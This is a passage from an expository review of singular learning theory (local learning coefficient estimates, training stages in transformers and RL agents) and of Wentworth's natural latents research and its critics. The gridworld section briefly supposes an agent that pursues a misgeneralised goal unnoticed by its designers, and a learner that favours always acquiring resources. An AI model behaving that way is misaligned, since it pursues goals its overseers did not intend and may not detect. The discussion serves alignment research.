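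Another weakness of the usual estimator is that it works on small batches of data to save time, and so loses the theoretical guarantee that its estimates are unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that it agreed with a slower, standard sampler on a small ReLU network, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. This is reassuring about the use of small batches, but both samplers used the same temperature, so they would probably overlook the same weakly curved directions. The right step size also varies between models and between regions of one model's parameter space. Lau and colleagues tuned it once per set of experiments, and warn that some of the resulting estimates may be poor.

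### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other, with about 50,000, learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. They smoothed each LLC curve, treated its plateaus as boundaries between stages, and looked for changes in the network during each stage.

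In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. The regression model at first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Both networks went through five stages, and the researchers found no significant change in either network during the fifth.

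Hoogland and colleagues detected these stages but did not predict them. SLT gave them a reason to look at plateaus in the LLC, but it didn't determine how many stages there would be, when they would start or what the network would learn in them. A network changes constantly during training, so a search through many measurements is likely to find some change in most periods. A comparison with boundaries drawn at arbitrary steps would show how much the plateaus add. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues did compare the LLC with standard measures of curvature, which did not show clear boundaries. This is some evidence that the LLC detects changes that simpler measures miss.

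The LLC also fell during some stages, whereas in the toy network of Chen and colleagues it rose at every transition as the loss dropped. The language model's LLC fell while the first parts of the induction circuit formed. The regression model's LLC fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while its performance on typical inputs was still improving. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that many of the regression model's weights had collapsed to zero and made others irrelevant. They say that no current theory of how networks develop explains such stages.

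These stages come close to refuting the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because the posterior does not switch to a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC. A defender could appeal to the smaller terms, which nobody has measured here, or deny that these slow changes are moves between two solutions. The hypothesis has survived so far partly because it allows replies like these.

### A solution that appears and then fades

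*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a prediction. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients, and the rule came from a fixed set of M rules. A network can memorise the M rules and identify which one generated the sequence, or it can use ridge regression, which also works for rules that were not in training.

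Other researchers had already noticed that at intermediate values of M, networks approach the general method and then move away from it. Carroll and colleagues reproduced this in a transformer with 2.65 million parameters. With 16 to 128 rules, its error on new rules fell and then rose again as it memorised the training rules, but with 362 or more it converged to ridge regression and stayed there.

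They explain this with the trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising always gives a lower loss on the training rules, but the memorising solution should become more complex as the number of rules grows, while the complexity of ridge regression stays the same. With few rules, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so training should go straight to it, but with more rules, training should pass through ridge regression first because it is simpler. This explains a result that was already known, but it also makes a prediction that nobody had measured and that could have turned out to be false. The LLC of the memorising solution should rise with M and overtake that of ridge regression at about the point where networks start to pass through ridge regression. The estimated LLCs matched both parts of this prediction.

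Two other results did not fit. The LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising above 32 rules, perhaps because they had memorised imperfectly. And by the free-energy formula, networks should eventually switch to memorising for any finite number of rules, but those trained on 362 or more did not. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have been too small, trained too briefly or lost their ability to change, or that training may differ from Bayesian learning in this respect. They investigated these explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

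### A billion parameters

Researchers have since applied SLT's methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores other models' answers). Ji and colleagues at UCLA point out that nobody in these studies had an independent account of what the measured parts of the network do, so it was hard to tell what an unusual estimate meant.

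They sought such an account for Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved checkpoints from its training. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. They removed or altered the outputs of individual components, observed how the predictions changed, and identified a circuit with five stages. They then measured how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters of each of the model's 144 components, at every checkpoint. If a component contributes more to the task, its parameters should have less freedom to vary without raising the loss, so the two measurements should change at the same times.

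They did to a moderate degree, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence that the geometry can be used to identify the components that matter. The 0.51 was also for the trace of the Fisher information, an ordinary summary of curvature that doesn't require SLT. A measure closer to the LLC, the number of constrained directions, tracked changes across the components as a group but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Ji and colleagues tested only tracking and did not use SLT to predict when the circuit would form.

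They found a serious problem with the usual way of estimating the LLC at this size. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own magnitude, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate partly described networks that behave differently from the trained one. When they kept the sampler close enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the prior, not the data. Their own measurements avoid this problem by staying inside a region where the predictions stay the same. Earlier estimates on large models may still be useful for comparing checkpoints, but their absolute values are hard to trust.

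Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use SLT to change networks. They measure how the posterior responds to small changes in the training data, and use this to choose data that steer training towards a desired solution. One of their targets is the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues observed the LLC and the network's structure changing together, but could not show that one caused the other. Intervening on the LLC can provide evidence about causation.

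### Reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) brought SLT closest to agents in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the highest expected reward it could achieve. They weighted each parameter setting w in proportion to e^(−nG(w)) times its prior, where G(w) is its estimated regret over n episodes. The episodes may come from earlier versions of the agent, so the estimate gives more weight to those that the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce. They proved that the free energy again has the form nG + λ log n, plus smaller terms.

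The theorem requires that no episode earn more than the best average return possible from its starting point. This is true in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but not in a game of chance, where a lucky player can beat the best average. Edmund Lau found an error in the original version of this condition, so one change to the theory came from a colleague's check rather than an experiment.

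Elliott and colleagues derived two predictions for ordinary training. Regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen stages in reinforcement learning, so the prediction about the LLC was the riskier one.

They tested it on a network that steers a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Most runs went through the same phases. The LLC estimates below come from 25 networks trained with the same settings.

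| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it can on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose at each transition, as predicted. It also fell gradually late in the final phase while the behaviour stayed the same, as if the network were finding a simpler way to produce it. The estimates required careful tuning. With the wrong settings, the sampler would improve the agent, move to policies no better than a generic one, or stay so close to its starting point that noise dominated the result.

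SLT did not predict when the agent would switch to the second phase. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of steps before the switch, using the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and the agent's effective horizon, a measure of how far ahead it values rewards. The formula's errors are at most about 9 percent, but its three coefficients came from the data. Elliott and colleagues reason that the incentive to leave the first phase grows when the agent is less patient and when the cheese is more often placed randomly. The free-energy formula implies that a larger gain in reward should make the switch happen sooner. Less patient agents did switch sooner, but in the fitted formula, placing the cheese randomly more often delays the switch. If the difference in LLC stays the same, this goes against the simplest reading of the theory.

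The experiment illustrates a safety problem. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, and a designer who mostly tested it with cheese in the corner might not have noticed. On the SLT view, such a policy can persist because it is simpler than the intended one, and not just because training was imperfect. Elliott and colleagues extend this to instrumental convergence. A single policy of always acquiring resources may be simpler than a separate policy for each environment, so a Bayesian learner could favor it even if it earns less reward. The gridworld experiment did not test this. The LLC can't show whether the network represents the cheese as a goal, so an agent foundations researcher would still need a definition of what the agent wants.

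### Whether training resembles Bayesian learning

Elliott and colleagues call the relation between their posterior and gradient descent an open problem. A commenter on John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) argues that the two differ greatly, because gradient descent depends only on the neighbourhoods it passes through. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. Gradient descent has nothing to guide it and needs on the order of e^(1000c) steps, for some constant c. If the network can learn the same solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the number falls to around e^(50c). Training therefore depends on how wide the paths between solutions are, as well as on how much volume surrounds each solution.

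The commenter's example is subset parity. A network receives a string of bits and must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, without being given the positions. Knowing all but one of the positions gives no advantage, so gradient descent can't learn the answer piece by piece, and the number of training steps it needs grows exponentially with the size of the solution. An ideal Bayesian learner would need only a modest amount of data. The commenter had not worked out the general argument mathematically or tested it, but it would explain why Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, and perhaps why some of Carroll and colleagues' networks never left ridge regression.

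Defenders of SLT have a partial reply. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves like sampling from a posterior. This is more plausible when training stays near one solution than when it moves a long way to another. Elliott and colleagues more modestly use the Bayesian learner to generate predictions, which they test on real training. The method is sound, but its successful predictions so far concern only the order of solutions and the direction in which the LLC changes. Predicting timing requires a theory of the paths training takes, which is still missing.

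### Whether a low LLC means a simple function

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, does not share the worry about Bayesian learning, because Skalse thinks experiments suggest that gradient descent is similar enough. Skalse objects that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients, fitted to 50,000 points, should do badly on new points, but a network with as many parameters can learn from 50,000 images and do well on new ones. (A commenter pointed out that some polynomial fits also improve as the number of coefficients grows.) Skalse argues that the difference lies in how parameters map to functions. In neural networks, far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones. SLT's general theorems don't specify this mapping, so they apply equally to models that generalise badly.

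Skalse offered a counterexample in which 15 parameters determine the five coefficients of a polynomial. The constant is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is the product of two others, and so on up to five for x⁴. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower LLC than simpler solutions. Daniel Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower LLC. A calculation suggests that every function has an LLC of 5/2 when the inputs cover an interval, because each coefficient adds 1/2 whether or not it is zero.

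The general point still holds, because other examples support it. In the model y = (1 + θ³)x, the loss around y = x grows as θ⁶, which gives an LLC of 1/6. Around y = 0, where θ is −1, the loss grows quadratically and the LLC is 1/2. By this measure, y = x is simpler than y = 0. Murfet accepted that such models exist, but answered that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter in a particular model, not the length of the shortest description of a function.

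Murfet then separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, which he thinks SLT comes close to answering. In Watanabe's theory, the expected error on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution, λ is its LLC and ν is another quantity called the singular fluctuation. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a very large model can have a small error. The other question is why neural networks in particular have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Murfet conceded that SLT doesn't answer this, and that he had met people who believed it did. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré suggested that Skalse begin with a table comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently says.

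Liam Carroll, whose introduction to SLT Skalse had criticised, considered the polynomial example pathological and expected the LLC to correlate with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed that it almost certainly does in neural networks. But the correlation is then an extra assumption about networks, which needs support from measurements or a separate proof. Murfet said that, for now, he values SLT for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training. Skalse thought SLT might well give a good account of phenomena such as grokking.

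## Natural latents: the theorem and the attempts to test it

Singular learning theory describes how a network learns, but not which concepts it learns. An AI system whose concepts had nothing in common with human ones would be hard to align, because its makers couldn't find "person" or "harm" inside it or check its goals. John Wentworth hopes to avoid this problem. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds, human and artificial, converge on much the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

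Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. He and David Lorell have also proved a theorem about when one mind's concept must be expressible in terms of another's. The proof is short and the theorem is sound, but they have so far had little success applying it to trained networks.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their concepts may still differ, because each agent may explain the connection between the parts with a different latent variable. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses to explain the connection. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then, in principle, work out the value of hers.

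She has this guarantee if and only if Λ is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, under which the parts are independent of each other once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, early rolls of a loaded die help to predict later ones only because they reveal how the die is loaded. Someone who already knows the loading learns nothing more from them. The second condition is redundancy, under which each part is enough to determine Λ:

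Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense if a viewer can tell it from any one of several small patches of a photograph. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium almost meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

The conditions are sufficient to make Alice's latent a function of Bob's. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because his latent accounts for all the dependence between them. Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these are always equal to each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

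Redundancy is also necessary. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share when Bob's latent is known. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty (entropy) about Alice's latent that remains when only one of the parts is known. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains when Bob's is known is at most

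ε_med + 2ε_red

The derivation follows the exact proof. Knowing X₁ would leave at most ε_red of uncertainty about Alice's latent. The rest of the uncertainty is information that X₁ and her latent share. Since X₂ almost determines her latent, this shared information is at most the information X₁ shares with X₂ plus another ε_red. X₁ and X₂ share ε_med.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Either batch alone also gives an approximate value for the bias, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016, for a fair coin.

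A close estimate of the bias doesn't satisfy the 2025 definition of redundancy, because the bias is a real number with infinitely many digits and no batch of flips determines them all. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a looser definition, which requires only that one part give nearly as much information about the latent as all the parts together. The bias comes fairly close to meeting this definition, since the first batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about it and the second adds about half a bit.

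To meet the stricter definition, Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser quantity, the median of the first batch, which for coin flips is the result that came up more often. The first batch determines the median exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, almost all from coins that are close to fair. By their formula, someone who knows the bias can have at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, and calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits. The uncertainty before any flips is one bit, so even the 0.12-bit bound is informative.

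The result depends on dividing the flips into batches. If each flip is a separate part, redundancy fails because one flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones, both for this reason and because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee depends on the two agents dividing the world into the same parts and making the same predictions about them. Small differences in their predictions can sometimes make the theorem fail badly, which *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives as the main remaining loophole. One reason is that the errors are averages, so a one-in-a-million possibility that involves a billion bits adds 1,000 bits to the average. The agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment. According to a comment on the *Natural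 Latents* announcement, a version of the theorem for reasoners that weigh hypotheses by program length, as AIXI does, avoids the problem.

Bob's latent also has to explain nearly all of the connection between the parts, which may be a serious obstacle in practice. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of a photograph, and Alice's latent is whether the photograph shows a tree, which is at most one bit of information. If Bob's model leaves even one bit of the connection between the halves unexplained, ε_med is at least 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about the tree. The halves of a real photograph share textures, lighting and camera noise, so a model could easily miss one bit.

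A natural latent does not always exist. Suppose one coin copies another 90 percent of the time. Neither coin's result determines the other's, so the only quantity that can be determined exactly from either coin alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the coins usually match. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts obey some strict constraint, such as having equal temperatures, and are independent once the shared value is known.

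Even where the guarantee holds, translating Bob's latent into Alice's may be hard. If Bob's latent is the product of two huge primes and Alice's is the smaller prime, hers is a function of his, but computing it could take an impractically long time. Bob's latent may also contain far more than Alice's. For example, it could be the whole left half of the photograph, which would satisfy the theorem even if Bob had no concept of a tree.

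The natural abstraction hypothesis goes well beyond the theorem. It requires that the world contain natural latents for things people care about, that trained minds represent them in a usable form, and that human words refer to them. Wentworth and Lorell give a plausible reason to expect trained minds to represent them. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited capacity benefits from using it. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. But they present this argument as intuition and have not proved that training produces such systems.

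### The plan of 2021 and the first experiments

In 2021, Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and a planned length of at least six months. He intended to simulate a physical system in detail, calculate which information about one region helps to predict distant regions, and see whether a short summary of that information was enough. If it was, he would check whether the summary matched concepts that people use. He would then train networks on environments whose abstractions he already knew and look for those abstractions inside the networks. At each stage he would use the results to look for new theorems, which would in turn suggest new tests. He hoped to end up with an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could list the natural concepts in any environment.

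This was a good plan for an empirical feedback loop, because each stage would check an assumption that the next one needed. But the first stage required an efficient way to calculate the summaries, since the direct method involves integrals over an enormous number of variables. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a progress report on the project, asked what software and how much computing power the experiments would use, and was told that the details would come later.

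By the end of 2022 Wentworth had tried several small experiments. He and another researcher tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but the attempt basically didn't work. He also tested an idea about how broad the minima of a network's loss are, using a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. A handful of digits that the network got wrong, or only barely right, dominated every effect he measured, and the phenomenon he was looking for mattered little.

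Wentworth got better results in another experiment, using small networks that generate images of digits from a list of input numbers. He measured how each pixel responds to a slight change in each input, then used singular value decomposition to find the combinations of inputs that change the image most. When he found inputs that made two networks produce approximately the same image, the ways in which each network could vary that image roughly agreed. He also found that chunks of the image that don't touch depended strongly on the same few combinations of inputs and were otherwise close to independent. This is a rough, local version of what the hypothesis predicts.

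Wentworth called this rough heuristic testing and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory. The agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because both had learned from the same images. Two networks that imitated those images well would vary them in similar ways even if their internal concepts were quite different. Also, if a generator has few inputs, distant parts of its image have to depend on the same few numbers. A comparison with untrained generators of the same size would have shown how much of the result came from learning. Wentworth acknowledged that the experiment showed little about the inside of the networks.

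In his 2022 review of the plan, Wentworth wrote that theory had progressed considerably faster than he expected, while applying it had gone slightly slower. He called this pattern "a potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality", but said the difference was too small to worry him yet.

### The 2023 critique

Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) were more worried. In *Natural Abstractions*, they reviewed the whole research programme, checked their understanding with Wentworth in person, and wrote full proofs of two of his earlier theorems. They thought it was good that someone was working on the subject. But almost two years after the project began, there had been no major experiment, although Wentworth had expected in April, September and December of 2021 to run some soon. They thought researchers who study the insides of networks were already making progress on whether different systems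 learn the same concepts, without needing his theory.

They also thought the existing theorems did little to support the hypothesis. None showed that the summaries are short, that there is a distinct set of natural concepts instead of a continuous range, or that training leads different minds to the same concepts. Wentworth had once written that the claim about short summaries was "basically proven", but he now agreed that he had been overexcited and had overstated it.

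Wentworth replied that he ran experiments when he could learn something from them about the right theory, not to impress other people. He said he had a good deal of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not in a form that outsiders could assess. The open questions were in the details, where an experimenter could easily measure the wrong thing. He also thought academics add formal detail too early, before they know which formal setting is right.

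This is a reasonable defence of testing ideas quickly and informally. An experimenter who doesn't know what to measure won't learn much from a large experiment. But private evidence is of little use to anyone else, and it doesn't address the worry about drift, because the person who built the theory also judges whether it fits. Small published tests with clear measurements would have helped both sides. Jenner and colleagues suggested one in an appendix, and Wentworth said he loved the idea.

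The critics had more influence on the mathematics, or at least they identified the same faults as Wentworth. Jenner and colleagues objected that his theorems applied in infinite limits, while useful concepts apply at limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Nate Soares, who had independently hoped for a theory like this at MIRI, raised a similar objection. He had asked what one of the theorems implied about the concept of a window, and learned that the theorem required infinitely many variables, though there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal and said he was already working on them. Natural latents, which he and Lorell developed later in 2023, work in finite systems and allow for error. The theory improved considerably because people examined its assumptions,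 not because of an experiment.

Jenner and colleagues' objection about the choice of variables is harder to answer. They imagine two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right. If the variables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side the pair is on, so they contain redundant information. But a physicist could equally well use the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundancy. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into neighbouring regions, and variables that mix distant regions are unnatural. Jenner and colleagues were not fully persuaded, because physicists often use centres of mass. Wentworth's answer is convincing for simulated physics, where positions are given, but it helps less inside a neural network,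 where we aren't told which activations are neighbours.

### The image editor

After dealing with approximation, Wentworth and Lorell turned to applications. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of Stable Diffusion, a network that generates pictures. They wanted to find natural latents inside the network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head, for instance, without changing the rest of the picture. They hoped to turn the editor into a simple product and learn from customers' reactions where the theory needed work.

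They knew that crossing the theory-practice gap usually takes many rounds of trial and error, even for a theory that is basically correct. They used the quickest and crudest method at every step, hoping it would either work or fail in an instructive way. The editor worked poorly, and by their own account they got almost no useful feedback. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". He later said it had done about as well as his earlier digit experiment, but that they had set a much higher standard. In the digit experiment, any natural-looking change had counted as a success.

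The failure was uninformative mainly because it had too many possible causes, a severe case of Duhem's problem. The picture might have no natural latent for a head, given the way they had divided it into parts. Even if it has one, the network might not represent it, or might represent it in a form their method couldn't detect. Or they might have found the right latent but changed it in a way that damaged other features. Each of these explanations was likely from the start because they had taken a shortcut at every step, and a bad picture looks much the same whichever one is true. They therefore had no reason to revise the theory and no way to tell which shortcut to replace first.

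They would not have learned much from a success either, because other people had already built editors that adjust the internal variables of image networks without using natural latents. To support the theory, Wentworth and Lorell's editor would have had to outperform those editors in a fair comparison, or its edits would have had to improve as the measured errors in mediation and redundancy fell.

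They could have learned more in the same months by testing one link at a time. For example, they could have made artificial pictures that were random except for one hidden variable, such as the colour of the light, that affected every region. They would then have known the natural latent in advance. If the method failed to find it in the pictures, the method would be at fault. If it succeeded there but found nothing in a network trained on them, the problem would probably lie in the training or in how the network stores information. Wentworth has said that his methods for calculating natural latents are useful for designing toy environments of this kind.

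He had learned from a failed test before. Some years earlier, he tested whether a simple mathematical definition could pick out an agent's model of the world from a description of the agent's physical parts. He used equations that biologists had developed for how the bacterium *E. coli* steers towards food, and looked for one very simple kind of probabilistic model. He recounts in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that the answer was extremely unstable because the definition left far too much undetermined. His equations for the match between model and bacterium were linear, so he could see what had gone wrong. He concluded that the definition was missing constraints, one of which might be that the parts of an agent's model must correspond to things in its environment. This small but complete feedback loop is one of the reasons he gives for studying abstraction.

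### After the editor

Later in 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate fluids have to decide which small-scale details to keep and which to replace with summary statistics, and they usually do this by hand. A theory of which information matters at a distance ought to let them automate those choices. The project had produced nothing notable by the end of the year.

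Fluid simulation is nevertheless a better test than image editing, because an experimenter can measure a simulator's error instead of judging whether an edit looks natural. The experimenter can then check whether a simulator that uses the theory's summaries has a lower error than existing simulators with the same amount of computing power. The theory would still need an efficient algorithm, which Wentworth lacked in 2021, and a failure could again reflect a poor algorithm rather than a flaw in the theory.

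By the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on another image generator. Wentworth prefers images to text because he wants to know how a network represents physical things, and words are already human summaries of them. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a picture is also a messy record, since its pixels depend on the lighting and camera angle, while text is much closer to the concepts people use. Wentworth has the better argument for testing the hypothesis, because a network trained on human text could learn human concepts simply from their presence in the text. Finding those concepts in the network would therefore be weak evidence that the world itself makes them natural to learn.

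A commenter also reminded Wentworth of his 2022 warning and asked how the difficulty of applying the theory compared with his expectations. He said it was about what he had expected, and that he was more worried that findings about current networks would not carry over to later ones. That is a fair concern about relying only on current networks, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the theory applies to no network, current or later.

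In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell turned to what they call the next foothold. Wentworth explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that natural latents specify which information a good summary has to contain, but reveal little about its form or the laws it should obey. For a gas, the theory might pick out pressure and temperature without giving the equation that relates them. He also asks why so many technical diagrams, from electrical circuits to flow charts, consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether natural descriptions always have this structure. One reader thought the reason lies in human limitations. A vast number of molecular interactions make methanol freeze at about −98°C and not −96°C, and nobody diagrams them because the result would be too complex for people to follow.

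Wentworth describes a second line of work, which starts from minds instead of physical systems. Researchers would train different networks on images or video, look inside them, and use whatever they have in common to learn what a natural concept is. This would reverse the usual order of the loop by putting measurement before definition. He considers this line of work wide open, and hopes that singular learning theory will provide part of the foundation.

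Other commenters thought the mathematics had come too early. One compared Wentworth with the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and recommended first studying many particular words in detail. The same commenter had already suspected that natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category of trees. Experiments could address this criticism by checking whether the same two conditions pick out both.

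### Gases and other ordinary systems

Wentworth's main source of feedback is ordinary physics. If concepts are natural because of how the world is, a theorist can study the world without looking inside any mind. His standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so even a superintelligence with very good measurements soon loses track of individual molecules. After that, its predictions depend on the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which collisions don't change. Anything that predicts the gas without simulating every molecule from perfect data has to use these quantities or something equivalent.

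This is a strong argument for one case, because it follows from well-tested physics and explains why minds with very different designs should agree. It is a weaker test of natural latents. Wentworth knew the answer beforehand, as Altair did with his list of examples, and success on a gas doesn't show that the definition works for less tidy concepts. Soares called it a "wild hope" that trees and windows resemble energy in this respect. Unlike energy, windows are not conserved, and a room containing them is far from equilibrium.

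The harder cases that Wentworth and Lorell discuss are more useful. In one, a programmer simulates a solid object moving through space. The program might track a set of connected particles, or a fixed grid of cells that switch on when part of the object is inside them. In either version, the particles or cells can also change during the simulation. A person would recognise the same object in every version, so a good definition should too. This directly tests the worry about the choice of variables, and a definition could easily fail.

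Most of this testing takes place in conversation. Wentworth reports that he and Lorell spend most of their time theorising and talking through such examples. When an idea seems workable, they spend a few days trying it on a small simulation, such as the Game of Life, chemicals that react as they spread, or an Ising model, in which tiny magnets tend to line up with their neighbours. These quick tests are probably more worthwhile than the image editor was, because a wrong answer is easier to trace in a simple system. But no one has published a systematic record of which definitions passed or failed.

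### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Indirect evidence also comes from researchers who weren't testing natural latents. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. For each item, such as a captioned picture, they found which other items each model represented most similarly. The more these neighbours overlapped between two models, the more alike the models' representations were. Better language models had representations more like those of vision models, although the two kinds of model had learned from different types of data. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge.

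The trend is evidence for the hypothesis, since nothing in the training forced a language model to arrange captions the way a vision model arranges the pictures they describe. But the best scores were about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues weren't sure whether to call that strong or weak. The measure also compares whole arrangements of items without identifying any particular latent, so it can't show whether a latent meets the two conditions.

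Older results are mixed on whether different networks learn similar structures. Jenner and colleagues list findings that separately trained image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and that language models of many sizes develop induction circuits. But they also cite work in which separate training runs of one language model generalised differently, and an experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group learned different representations, in different orders, even when the architecture and the order of the data were the same.

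In 2026, *An Ontology of Representations* criticised researchers' optimism that any sufficiently capable intelligence will discover the same natural divisions in reality. Other recent critics propose that networks and brains resemble each other to the extent that they developed under similar constraints. They point out that the representations of different species, individuals and networks differ in systematic ways that suit their circumstances, which is hard to explain if they are all converging on one best description.

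*Abstractions are not Natural*, written after a conversation with Alex Altair and others, makes a similar case with thought experiments. In one, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. In another, two systems play a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the middle black and the rim white. If their memory is limited, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim". If systems converge only when their senses, surroundings, limitations and goals are all alike, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

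The pixel game is consistent with the theorem. Each round starts from a random pattern, so the pixels have nothing in common for a latent to explain, and the only natural latent is a constant. But the game shows that a system can need concepts, such as "top half", that aren't natural latents. If "justice" or "harm" is also such a concept, a complete theory of natural latents would not help anyone find it in an AI system. One commenter on Wentworth's 2025 plan made the same point about love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work.

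A defender of the hypothesis replied to the essay by stating what would refute it. Limited systems may learn different subsets of the natural concepts because their senses and goals differ. But highly capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment should converge even if their goals differ, and if they didn't, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The defender also expects natural concepts to be discrete, so agents shouldn't use a continuous range of blends between them. For example, different systems might track a turning gear's speed or its temperature, but they shouldn't track arbitrary mixtures of the two.

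This makes the hypothesis testable, but the condition about capability lets its defenders blame any failure on the systems not being capable enough. To prevent that, an experimenter would have to set a standard of capability in advance. They could then train a series of networks in one environment, change their goals in small steps, and see whether the learned concepts change smoothly or jump from one to another.

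### A direct test

None of this evidence comes from measuring mediation and redundancy in trained networks, though existing methods would allow it. Researchers could start with data that divide naturally in two, such as pairs of video frames a few seconds apart, and train several networks with different designs and training objectives to predict one frame from the other. They could then take a candidate latent from one network, such as a direction in its activations that seems to represent the colour of a car.

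To test redundancy, they would train separate predictors to recover the latent, one from the first frame alone and one from the second. The remaining uncertainty is an estimate of the redundancy error. To test mediation, they would check whether one frame still helps predict the other once the latent is known. Finally, they would try to recover the latent from the other networks' internal variables.

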